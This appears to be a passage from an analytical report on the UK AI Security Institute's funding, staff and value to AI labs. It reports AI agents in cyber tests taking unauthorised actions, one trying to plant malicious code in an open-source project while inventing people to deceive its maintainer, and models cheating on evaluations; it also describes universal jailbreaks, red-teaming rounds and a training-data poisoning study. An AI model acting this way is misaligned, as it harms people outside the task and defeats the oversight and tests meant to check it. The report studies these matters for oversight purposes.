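That is about £39 million, or 60% of the institute's £66 million. If the October money brings the budget to about £90 million a year, the share falls to 44%. OpenAI runs its own models, so it pays only for the chips and electricity, not this full cost.

The estimate depends heavily on the date. OpenAI had reported a median of just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). At that level the institute's bill would have been about $13 million, or 15% of its budget. The rise from $600 to $2,400 is two doublings, which fits well with the pace Emberson estimated in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. One more doubling would take the hypothetical bill to $106 million, more than the institute's entire budget before it was increased, though growth that fast cannot last long, even at OpenAI.

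The institute's staff may not need nearly as much. OpenAI's researchers build new models, and much of their AI use probably goes on experiments that a tester has no reason to run. Cheaper open models could also do some of the institute's routine work. But if heavy use of AI makes a lab's researchers much more productive, the institute's equally able staff will find it harder to discover things about a model that the lab does not already know.

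A discount on this everyday use would therefore be worth much more to the institute than free testing.

### What the labs supply

The labs give the institute more than an ordinary account. McFadyen and colleagues say their cyber tests used a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic provided for evaluation. In September 2025, AISI said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it "in-depth model access", including tools and safeguard details unavailable to the public. Neither source mentions a price.

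The cost per attempt that the institute published in March shows that it tracks what its tests would cost, but not that it pays that amount. An unreleased model may not have a list price, and a few thousand dollars of use is trivial to a company with Anthropic's revenue. Labs may well waive the charge for testing before release, but there is no public evidence that they do, or that they give the institute's staff a discount on released models.

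The evidence about METR, an American non-profit that tests models, is better. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR's website on its early, informal work with labs before they released models, and lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that gave METR non-public access and "provided compute credits to support evaluation research". So at least two leading labs have subsidised an outside tester. A forum comment by a user called ofirpress suggests that labs usually give free credits only to people whose tests are already popular. That is one person's experience, but it fits the idea that labs subsidise testers whose results will attract attention.

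A tester might go easy on a lab that supplies its computing power. This risk looks small for the institute because, on the estimates above, it could pay for its tests from its own budget. METR and other testers without public money have more reason to worry about losing a lab's computing credits.

A lab's limits on use could distort the results even if the testers are honest. If the limits left testers only 5 million tokens per attempt, then by the same arithmetic they would measure a score of about 12% for the model that solves 30% of tasks with 50 million. The published numbers would be accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the model was much less dangerous than it is. The lab might set a low limit without meaning to mislead anyone, because its chips are busiest just before a launch. The institute's advice to publish the token budget with the score partly addresses this, and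 it would help more if testers also published who set the limit.

If the lab runs the model during testing, it can also in principle record each task and reply, unless an agreement or a technical barrier prevents it. The lab could then train its next model on the institute's private test questions, deliberately or by accident, and that model's score would overstate its real ability. A lab that recognised the institute's account could also serve it a more cautious version of the model, and the score could then understate the model's ability. There is no sign that any lab has done either to the institute.

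Paying the full price would not fix any of these problems, because they come from where the model runs. One check is to repeat some of the tests after release through a customer account that the lab does not recognise, and compare the results. Commenters replying to ofirpress said that another testing group already makes such "mystery shopper" checks. This method can only find problems after launch, and it does not work for versions without safeguards, which customers never get.

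Owning more computers would not solve the problem either. When American labs reportedly withheld new models from the institute in September 2026, its access to Isambard-AI did not help it test them. It could still test open models and closed models already on sale, but had to wait for the rest.

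## Who works at the institute, and what do they know that labs do not?

The institute can afford the computing for most of its tests, so its standing probably depends more on its staff. It has over 100 researchers and engineers from AI companies, universities and charities, and works closely with people from the intelligence agencies. The labs have many more people who can build and study AI models, but find it much harder to get what the British state knows about weapons, espionage and cyberattacks.

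### From one researcher to more than a hundred

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join two months earlier, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report. Eleven weeks later, the research team had over 50 years of experience between them. Hogarth's second report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the figure at 150 years. Later reports counted people instead of adding up their years of experience. A combined total makes a small team sound large, since ten people with five years each have 50 years between them.

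| Date | Technical researchers or staff |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 |
| February 2024 | 23 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 |
| End of 2024 (target) | 50 to 60 |
| Year to March 2026 | Over 100 |

The February figure and the target come from Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, the May figure from AISI's *Fourth progress report*, and the latest figure from DSIT's annual report. The early counts were of "technical researchers", while DSIT counted "technical staff", which may also include software engineers and other specialists. The team may therefore have grown by less than the difference between the counts.

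There seems to be no official figure for the institute's total staff. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which is too low if the institute already had that many technical staff, because it also employs people in policy, strategy and operations. In October the institute's strategy principal left to run a charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation. The charity's announcement, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, said the institute had grown "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. That implies at least 200 people, or about one non-technical employee for every technical one. But the charity was introducing its new chief executive and had no need to be exact about the size of her previous employer.

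OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ thousands of people. They do not regularly publish the size of their safety teams, but a lab with 4,000 staff would need only 100 of them, or one in 40, working on safety to match the institute's technical staff. AISI's *About* gives seven examples of the institute's research areas, from cyber misuse to the control of AI systems that do not behave as intended. If 100 people were divided evenly among those seven areas, each team would have about 14 people and several companies' models to study.

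Peter Wallich, who used to advise on AI risk at the institute, said that safety staff and investment at public institutions do not grow as fast as private AI research, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. The institute's hiring supports this. It took about two years to add 70 technical staff. In November 2026, a month after the government promised it more money, its careers page listed no open technical jobs, though that may only have been a gap between hiring rounds.

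### Four careers

Geoffrey Irving joined the institute as a research director in early 2024 and later became its chief scientist. He had previously worked at three of the best-known AI research groups. At Google Brain he co-led work on getting neural networks to prove theorems, and at OpenAI he led a team called Reflection, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. He then ran DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on the safety of language models and more general AI systems.

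Someone with that background knows roughly how two of the labs work and what their safety teams worry about. This knowledge may partly make up for the institute's lack of information about how current models are trained, but it goes out of date quickly. A researcher who left a lab at the start of 2024 has not seen from inside how it built any of the models the institute now tests.

Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined at the same time to lead research on the effects of AI on society. Researchers in his field have long run careful experiments on people, and the institute needs that experience to find out whether a chatbot can change someone's mind. Labs can hire psychologists too, but a university professor can more easily join a government body for a few years than a company whose products he may want to criticise afterwards.

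Jade Leung came from OpenAI in October 2023 and became chief technology officer within about seven months. Her team at OpenAI had worked on governance, the rules and institutions for managing AI, so she probably brought knowledge of how the lab makes decisions as much as engineering skill.

Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the red team, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Young researchers like him, whom a lab would gladly have hired, matter as much as the senior recruits. In May 2024 the institute announced a San Francisco office to help it find such people, though by November 2026 its careers page listed only British cities as work locations.

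### Who runs it now

Most of the institute's senior leaders changed during 2026. In August, Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete would replace him as director and that Nate Burnikell would be chief strategy officer. In November, both signed the letter to the prime minister as directors.

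De Zoete's career has been in politics and business. He was a special adviser in the education department and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*), and he founded a company that helped people manage their household bills. As Sunak's adviser on AI, he led the government's work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell is a career civil servant who worked on Covid-19 and on housing Ukrainian refugees. He was head of safety at the taskforce and later, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, led the institute's research and evaluation teams.

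Leung left her full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced that she would become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new government team that coordinates AI policy. It said she would also take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The careers page now lists Irving as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, another professor, as a former research director.

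The institute therefore lost its chief scientist and chief technology officer within a few months, and its two directors have spent little or none of their careers in AI research. That will matter if labs cooperate because they respect particular scientists. If labs care more about the skill of the testing teams, the new leaders may even help, since de Zoete has known the people who run the labs' relationship with Britain since it began in Downing Street. Access got worse in September, but the White House's request explains that better than the staff changes do.

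### How a government department hires AI researchers

Civil service jobs normally go to the best candidate in an open competition. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, that this was too slow for hiring people whom AI companies could take from application to first day in a week. By law, the commission can exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it then tried out "class approvals", which let the institute fill several jobs of a certain type without asking permission for each person.

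The institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report on the people it hired. The commission began with a small number of posts, allowed more as it gained confidence in the reports, and has since extended the method to other organisations. Wallich told GovInsider that standard interview panels and anonymous recruitment, which are meant to make hiring fairer, can make it harder to recognise people with unusual technical skills.

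The commission publishes the names of the most senior people hired this way. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments across government between April and October 2025, 15 of them at the institute. Pay Band 2 is normally the grade of a director, who might run a large part of a department. Four of the institute's 15 were research engineers or software engineers, who are listed because the commission counts people by salary as well as by rank.

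All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments. The other 18 people on the list were on secondment, meaning another employer had lent them to the government. The institute also uses secondments and consultants, but apparently did not fill its senior technical jobs through secondments under this scheme.

Two-year contracts make it easier to hire people who want to try government without leaving industry for good. They also weaken the continuity that secure funding should provide. The commission approved the institute's head of testing and head of alignment only until about spring 2027. If the two leave then, the lab staff who have learned to work with them will have to start again with their successors.

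### A tenth of the pay

Staff below senior leadership at the institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to The Star. Many turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Hogarth had already written in 2023 that pay for machine-learning researchers had "ballooned". Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported that he saw persuading leading researchers to join as the hardest part of building the taskforce, and that the labs also attracted them with prestige and the chance to learn.

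The institute tops up the salaries of technical staff with what AISI's *Careers* calls a "technical talent allowance". It also pays a generous 28.97% of base salary into a pension. Base salary excludes the allowance, so the pension contribution for someone paid £145,000 in total is less than £42,000. This puts the whole package below £187,000, or about $250,000. A $2 million package from a lab would be at least eight times as much.

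Paying 100 people $2 million each would cost the institute about £150 million a year, more than twice its £66 million budget. Even the October 2026 increase would not cover the difference. Because the institute cannot compete on pay, it has to attract people who want something else from the job.

The institute offers early access to several companies' models, freedom to publish and no pressure to release a product. Some staff described the work to the New York Times as a "tour of duty". Irving argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination was important and had too few resources. People who accept a tenth of the pay for such reasons are likely to be unusually worried about AI already. This probably makes them determined testers, though a lab might suspect them of looking for bad news.

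### Who leaves, and where they go

The institute does not seem to publish a turnover rate. Rajkumar left in August 2024 after two years in government, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved up to run AI policy in the science department in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to intelligence work. Wallich went to Constellation, an American AI safety non-profit, and the strategy principal went to the Cooperative AI Foundation.

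None of these people is known to have gone straight from the institute to a frontier lab, but they are a poor sample because most were managers or advisers. Labs mainly want researchers and engineers, whose moves rarely make the news. The picture will be clearer in 2027, when the 15 two-year appointments made in 2025 start to run out and their holders decide whether to stay.

### What the state knows

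AI labs can hire almost any machine-learning researcher they want, but hiring does not give them access to a government's secrets. Britain learns about weapons programmes from its spies, allies and defence scientists, and about cyberattacks from agencies that monitor foreign hackers. Some former officials join AI companies, but secrecy laws still bind them, and they stop seeing new intelligence when they leave government.

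If a model gives a tester detailed advice on making a biological weapon, a biologist at the lab can check the advice against published research. A government specialist may also know the stage at which past attempts failed, and so whether the model solves the hard part or just repeats the easy ones. The lab needs to know this to decide how strong its safeguards must be. They have to catch an answer that could help someone commit mass murder without treating every accurate answer about microbes as dangerous, which would annoy thousands of scientists.

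Similar knowledge helps in cybersecurity. A company's engineers can see that a model broke into a test network, but an agency that tracks foreign hackers can say whether hackers already use the same methods and whether defenders would notice.

The institute has strengthened the security side of its work since it changed its name. Beaumont had been GCHQ's chief AI officer and, according to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, has led an AI research lab and managed the response to major terrorist incidents. The institute's advisory board includes national security figures as well as the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. In July 2025 the institute also started looking for experts on criminals who use AI, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported.

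The two groups may be unable to share some information even though they work in the same organisation. The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but many sensitive jobs need Security Clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, for the most secret work, usually requires ten. A foreign engineer who arrives on a 24-month contract may qualify for Security Clearance only at about the time the contract ends. Wallich said that such rules can keep experts out of classified discussions where their technical knowledge is needed.

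Secrecy also limits what the institute can give a lab. It may have to tell the lab that a model's answer is dangerous without explaining why. The lab can then block that answer but may not know which similar ones to block.

### Which expertise do labs want?

In a September 2025 post about its work with government testers in Britain and the United States, Anthropic praised them for combining machine learning skill with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and assessing threats. A company is bound to be polite about governments it works with, so what labs do with the testers' results is better evidence of how much they value that expertise.

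The best-documented results, the red team's attacks on the anthrax chatbot and on ChatGPT, relied more on machine learning. Neither attack seems to have needed secret information, and Davies says companies try to fix such faults anyway. But a finding that depended on classified knowledge would probably never be published, so the institute's public record is bound to make machine-learning skill look more important than it is.

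The labs also have plenty of skilled people who could attack their own models, but a hundred more are useful, partly because a lab's best researchers have many other things to do before a launch. The institute's testers also study rival companies' products side by side, and they have found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot examine each other's safeguards from inside. The institute has to protect each company's secrets, but its testers can still try on one model a kind of attack that worked on another.

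The state's knowledge is the better explanation for why a lab would want a government tester as well as its own staff and private firms, but it does not fully explain why the tester should be British. OpenAI and Anthropic can ask the American government for classified advice, and that government has larger intelligence agencies. The British institute needs good machine-learning researchers partly because its secrets alone would not make it worth the trouble of working with for an American lab. Without those researchers, its specialists could identify a dangerous answer but would struggle to get a well-protected model to produce it.

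### Do shared careers weaken independence?

People at the institute often have ties to the labs whose models it tests. Irving and Leung both worked at OpenAI, Irving also worked at DeepMind, and Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic. According to a copy of an institute job advertisement on Jobs Radar, new hires will work with former staff of all three companies. A critic could reasonably object that such people will go easy on friends and former colleagues, or that they share the labs' ideas about which dangers matter and will miss the rest.

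The two-year contracts add to this worry, because someone whose job ends next year may not want to embarrass a possible employer. Even staff who don't intend to leave might be careful what they say in public about a company that could one day offer them ten times their salary.

Matt Clifford, who designed much of Britain's AI strategy, took a job at Anthropic in 2026 while he was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder. He resigned as chair in September after an MP raised concerns about a conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Clifford did not work for the institute, and holding both roles at once is a more direct conflict than holding one after the other. But he had helped to shape the policies that govern his new employer, and an institute official who moved to a lab would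 face the same suspicion.

Defenders of the institute can reply that it has little choice but to hire from the labs. Until recently, almost everyone who knew how to build or test the most advanced models had learned at a handful of companies, and a team without that experience would be easier to mislead. Many of the staff gave up a great deal of money to leave the industry. Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares when he joined, and the company's value has since risen more than two-hundredfold.

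Ambition may also favour independence, at least on the red team. A young researcher who wants a job at a lab will impress it more by breaking its safeguards than by failing to. This is less true of managers who decide how strongly to word a public report, or whether to complain when a lab cuts testing short. Those decisions leave few traces, and readers can learn little about them from the attacks the institute has published.

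The reply is convincing about hiring from labs, but it does not justify leaving conflicts of interest to individual judgement. Civil servants must declare interests that could affect their work, and the institute could go further by publishing a rule that nobody tests a model from a company in which they own shares. Anthropic is now on the stock market, so its former employees can sell their shares much more easily than Hogarth could in 2023.

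## What has the institute's research given the labs?

Labs have made the most use of the institute's attacks on their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of faults that government testers found and the fixes that followed. The institute's measurements of what models can do have been more useful to governments and security experts than to labs, though they also give labs an outside check on their own claims. No lab seems to have said publicly that it postponed a launch because of the institute's findings.

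### Two years of tests in one report

In December 2025 the institute published its first overview of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of research on more than 30 models. The testers used several methods, because a model can answer factual questions well and still be little help to someone trying to do harm. Sets of automatically marked questions measure knowledge. In longer tasks, the model plans an experiment or attacks a simulated network. In "uplift" studies, people attempt a task with or without a model's help. These studies come closest to measuring the danger outside a laboratory.

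The institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 questions, one on biology and one on chemistry, and tested them on people with PhDs or similar experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored up to about 61%, or 1.6 times the biologists' score.

In one uplift study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory plans for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan of those who had only the internet. Their success rate was less than 4.7 times as high, because odds compare successes with failures. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, about 54% of the group with a model would have. The margin of error is wide, from 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds, but even the lowest figure is a large effect.

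Other results showed how quickly models had changed:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone new to the profession | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Simplified steps a model would need to copy itself | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
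| Expert time needed to break safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

The published results are of limited use to a lab because the institute left out the names of models and companies. A safety team at Anthropic could not tell from them whether OpenAI's filters were better than its own. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute also passes findings to companies directly and helps them decide how to release their models. Those private findings are probably more useful to a lab than the public summary.

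One public result does bear on how labs spend their money. In work with Gray Swan, an AI security company, the institute found that differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. A lab therefore can't expect its next model to be harder to misuse just because it is more capable. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

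### An outside check on Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was too good at hacking to release safely to the public. Epoch AI, a research group, pointed out that sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating. They had some reason to, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it.

The institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview, so it could give a better-informed answer. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

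Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The simulated network also had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once inside, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial site, where it got stuck in the office computers before reaching the machinery.

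These results supported Anthropic's claim that the model was a large step forward, but did not establish that it could break into a bank. A few weeks later, they also supported the sceptics' case, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the company network in 3 of 10 attempts. By then the institute had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial site in 3 of 10.

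Anthropic gained independent confirmation from the institute. But it announced the restrictions on Mythos Preview before the institute published, and the public record does not show whether earlier private results from the institute influenced that decision.

### Tracking hacking ability across companies

The institute also uses its cyber tests to estimate how fast the danger is growing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the best models' time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

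The estimate has clear weaknesses. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure how much better the newest models are. AISI also reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats may get the answer without the hacking skill the task is meant to measure. However, the estimate of 4.7 months does not depend on any one model before Mythos, since leaving one out keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

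A lab can measure its own models this way, but tracking the trend requires testing the best model at each date, whichever company made it. Anyone with enough money and expertise can do that once a model is on sale. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a private group, which used ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. METR's results for software tasks imply 4.2 months. These similar results make the institute's estimate more credible but less distinctive. The institute's main advantage is that it can sometimes test a model before the public can use it.

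The institute's comparison of open and closed models helps labs estimate how long their safeguards can delay misuse. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. It found that closed models were four to seven months ahead, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. With a gap this short, criminals may soon be able to get similar abilities from open models without having to get past any safeguards.

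Some of the open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The institute warned that the result does not predict how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

### Can a chatbot change someone's vote?

In December 2025 the journal *Science* published the institute's large experiments on political persuasion. Participants discussed political issues with different AI models. The researchers measured participants' views before and after the discussions and compared them with those of a control group. They also gave open models of different sizes the same additional training to isolate the effect of model size.

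Larger models changed people's minds more, but training a model specifically to persuade made a bigger difference than increasing its size. With that training, a small open model could rival a much larger commercial one. Telling a model to fill the conversation with facts also made it more persuasive, but more of its claims were wrong. AISI found similar losses of accuracy after training for persuasion, which matters to any company that might reward its chatbot for winning people over.

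The findings of a related study were better for the labs. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to look into election issues in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The institute then ran experiments comparing chatbots with ordinary internet searches, and found that both made people better informed by almost exactly the same amount.

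Labs have the money and the users to run such experiments, but few readers would trust a company's own finding that its chatbot does not mislead voters. The institute's findings are easier to trust because it has no product to defend. But this research is mainly useful to the public and to election officials, and no lab appears to have announced a change to a model because of it.

### Inspect and other free tools

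The institute released Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations, in April 2024. Testers use it to send tasks to a model, give the model tools and mark the results. The institute has since added dozens of ready-made tests, secure environments for risky ones, and a program for searching records of what a model did. In June 2026 it released parts of the software that its own engineers use to run tests.

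Shared software could save both sides time. If a lab's engineers use Inspect, the institute can give them a test to run on a new model, and they can rerun it to check a surprising score. It is unclear how much the labs use Inspect for their own testing, partly because anyone can download it without telling the institute.

Even heavy use of Inspect would not necessarily improve the institute's standing, because labs can use the software for free without giving the institute access to their models. Inspect may still help indirectly by making the institute better known among the engineers who decide which outside testers are worth their time.

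### Breaking safeguards and repairing them

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests, so an attacker does not need a new one for each request. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

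The best evidence of what labs do about these findings comes from the labs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describe months of work on particular products. For later models, OpenAI gave shorter accounts in its system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which are documents that a lab publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.

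| Models | What the testers found | What the lab did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | Over a dozen faults or groups of faults | Repaired the product, changed how it enforced its rules and retrained filters | The institute judged the safeguards much stronger |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Several kinds of fault, found by British and American testers | Patched some and redesigned the safeguards because of one | Testing continued on later versions |
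| GPT-5.5 (2026) | A universal jailbreak, after six hours | Updated the safeguards several times | The institute could not check the final version |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | Worked to block each reported attack | The institute expected to find similar ones |

OpenAI's 2025 work with the institute lasted from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. One set of repairs closed gaps that let harmful material through without any filter checking it. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attacker found one.

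Anthropic's redesign is the most impressive response. The company restructured its safeguards to address the weakness behind a jailbreak, rather than only blocking that jailbreak. This takes much more work than a patch, but it can stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. However, Anthropic credited "government red-teamers" without saying whether they were British or American, so the institute may deserve all, some or none of the credit for finding the weakness.

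The two later cases are less reassuring. The institute could not check whether the final fixes to GPT-5.5 worked because the version OpenAI supplied was set up incorrectly, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 let it carry out long hacking tasks and did not seem to make it less capable. OpenAI tried to block the jailbreaks it knew about, then released the model.

The times in these accounts don't show that safeguards got weaker after 2025. The seven-hour test concerned biological misuse, which labs guard against most heavily. The later tests concerned hacking, where many requests are legitimate and a strict filter would block security professionals. The testers had also become more practised. In both years, OpenAI let them see the reasoning of the model that checks for harmful answers, which a real attacker could not see.

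### Thanks, repairs and delays

Labs often credit the institute in public. The GPT-5.6 system card has separate sections on the institute's tests of the model's alignment, of how well people can monitor its reasoning, and of its safeguards. Anthropic lists the institute with the US centre and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. These mentions confirm that the institute had access, but they don't show whether the labs acted on its results.

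A repair is better evidence because it takes engineers' time. Both companies made repairs before release that they credit to government testing. These repairs support the minister Kanishka Narayan's statement, quoted by the UK government, that the institute works with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used". But his description fits individual faults better than whole systems, since OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 to the public while the institute still expected to be able to break it.

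A delayed launch would be even stronger evidence, since it costs a lab money and gives its rivals time. None of these accounts mentions one. Labs might not disclose a delay, but they describe the repairs in some detail, and a lab that had postponed a launch for safety would have reason to say so publicly.

OpenAI may have had good reasons not to wait. Safeguards have several layers, and a jailbreak that gets past the filters may still lead to a banned account. If the institute can always find another jailbreak, a lab that waited for the institute to fail might never release anything. A lab could instead set a standard in advance, such as how many hours an expert must need to find a jailbreak, and hold back any model that falls short. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has used the institute's results this way.

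The institute affected Anthropic differently in the summer of 2026. During the institute's cyber tests, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. A human rejected it, and investigators found no harm to anyone.

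Anthropic responded by pausing some outside cyber evaluations and tightening its containment and monitoring. It also reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The institute had discovered something important about the model's behaviour, but partly because its test gave the model internet access with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. A lab could reasonably conclude that the institute finds serious problems but that its testing can also create them.

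Google DeepMind does not seem to have published anything comparable on which faults the institute found or what the company changed as a result. AISI does name it among the companies that have worked with the institute to test their most advanced models, and the two signed a new research agreement in December 2025.

Joint research is another sign that labs value the institute's scientists, because a company has to commit its own researchers. In October 2025 the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, published what AISI called the largest study so far of planting harmful material in a model's training data. They found that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. Irving also worked with researchers from several leading labs on a 2025 paper about monitoring models' written reasoning, which OpenAI cites in the GPT-5.6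 system card.

### Beside the labs' own research

The institute published about 40 posts on its website from February to October 2026, and roughly 30 of them presented research or tools. That is a respectable output for about a hundred technical staff, but the labs can put far more effort into a single question. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to about 80 chips running for a year, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. In 2025, it ran three campaigns to test its biological safeguards that took more than 5,000 hours.

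The labs can also do things that no outside tester can, above all change how a model is trained. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which GPT-5.6 resisted 5.8% of a set of jailbreaks for high-risk biological requests, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. The comparison exaggerates the progress, because OpenAI chose attacks designed to beat its earlier models and switched off its other safeguards. The improvement is still large, and OpenAI achieved it by training the model against automated attackers. The institute can show that such training is needed or check whether it worked.

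The institute works mainly on measuring models, attacking them and studying their effects on people. It can be useful to the labs without beating them at everything, because a small team with different ideas can find faults that a very large search misses. On one measure, the best jailbreak from OpenAI's own searches worked on 10% of hacking tasks at first and on none after repairs. Yet the institute's experts still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on the same model, often within hours.

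### Could a lab get the same elsewhere?

Labs can also get those different ideas from private organisations. Four of them also attacked GPT-5.6, for more than a month, and OpenAI gave them much the same inside view of the safeguards as it gave the institute. Before launch, OpenAI fixed everything they found. If they would have found the institute's jailbreaks too, OpenAI gained little from the institute's work except a second opinion.

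OpenAI could test this by comparing the teams' findings. Suppose the institute and a private firm each find 12 faults and only 3 of them are the same. If the two teams searched independently and all the faults were equally easy to find, a standard estimate of the total is:

12 × 12 ÷ 3 = 48 faults

Suppose OpenAI's team and the institute's team each found 12 faults, and 3 were the same. Together they would have found 21 of an estimated 48, so about 27 would remain, and dropping either team would be a mistake. If 10 of the 12 were the same, they would have found 14 faults together, about the estimated total, and one team would be nearly redundant. Neither OpenAI nor the institute has published how much their findings overlap, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

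The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 suggests that OpenAI can manage without the institute. In the system card's section on jailbreak testing, OpenAI credited its own staff, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and four private firms, but did not mention the institute. The White House's reported request that month to withhold new models may explain the omission better than any judgement about the quality of the institute's work. But OpenAI did not treat the institute's approval as necessary for releasing its most capable widely available model to date. The private firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which suggests that this kind of testing may become less productive as models get harder to break.

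Private testers are a weaker substitute for the institute when a lab needs people to believe the result. A firm that OpenAI pays has a reason to please OpenAI and may need its permission to publish. Few private testers can compare unreleased models from rival companies, although METR has won several labs' trust without being part of a government.

According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British institute and the US centre use different tests. A company that submits a model to both may get two results that it cannot easily compare, and neither is an approval it could show to customers worldwide. A private firm working to the lab's own specification would not cause that problem, but it would be less likely to test for something the lab had not thought of.

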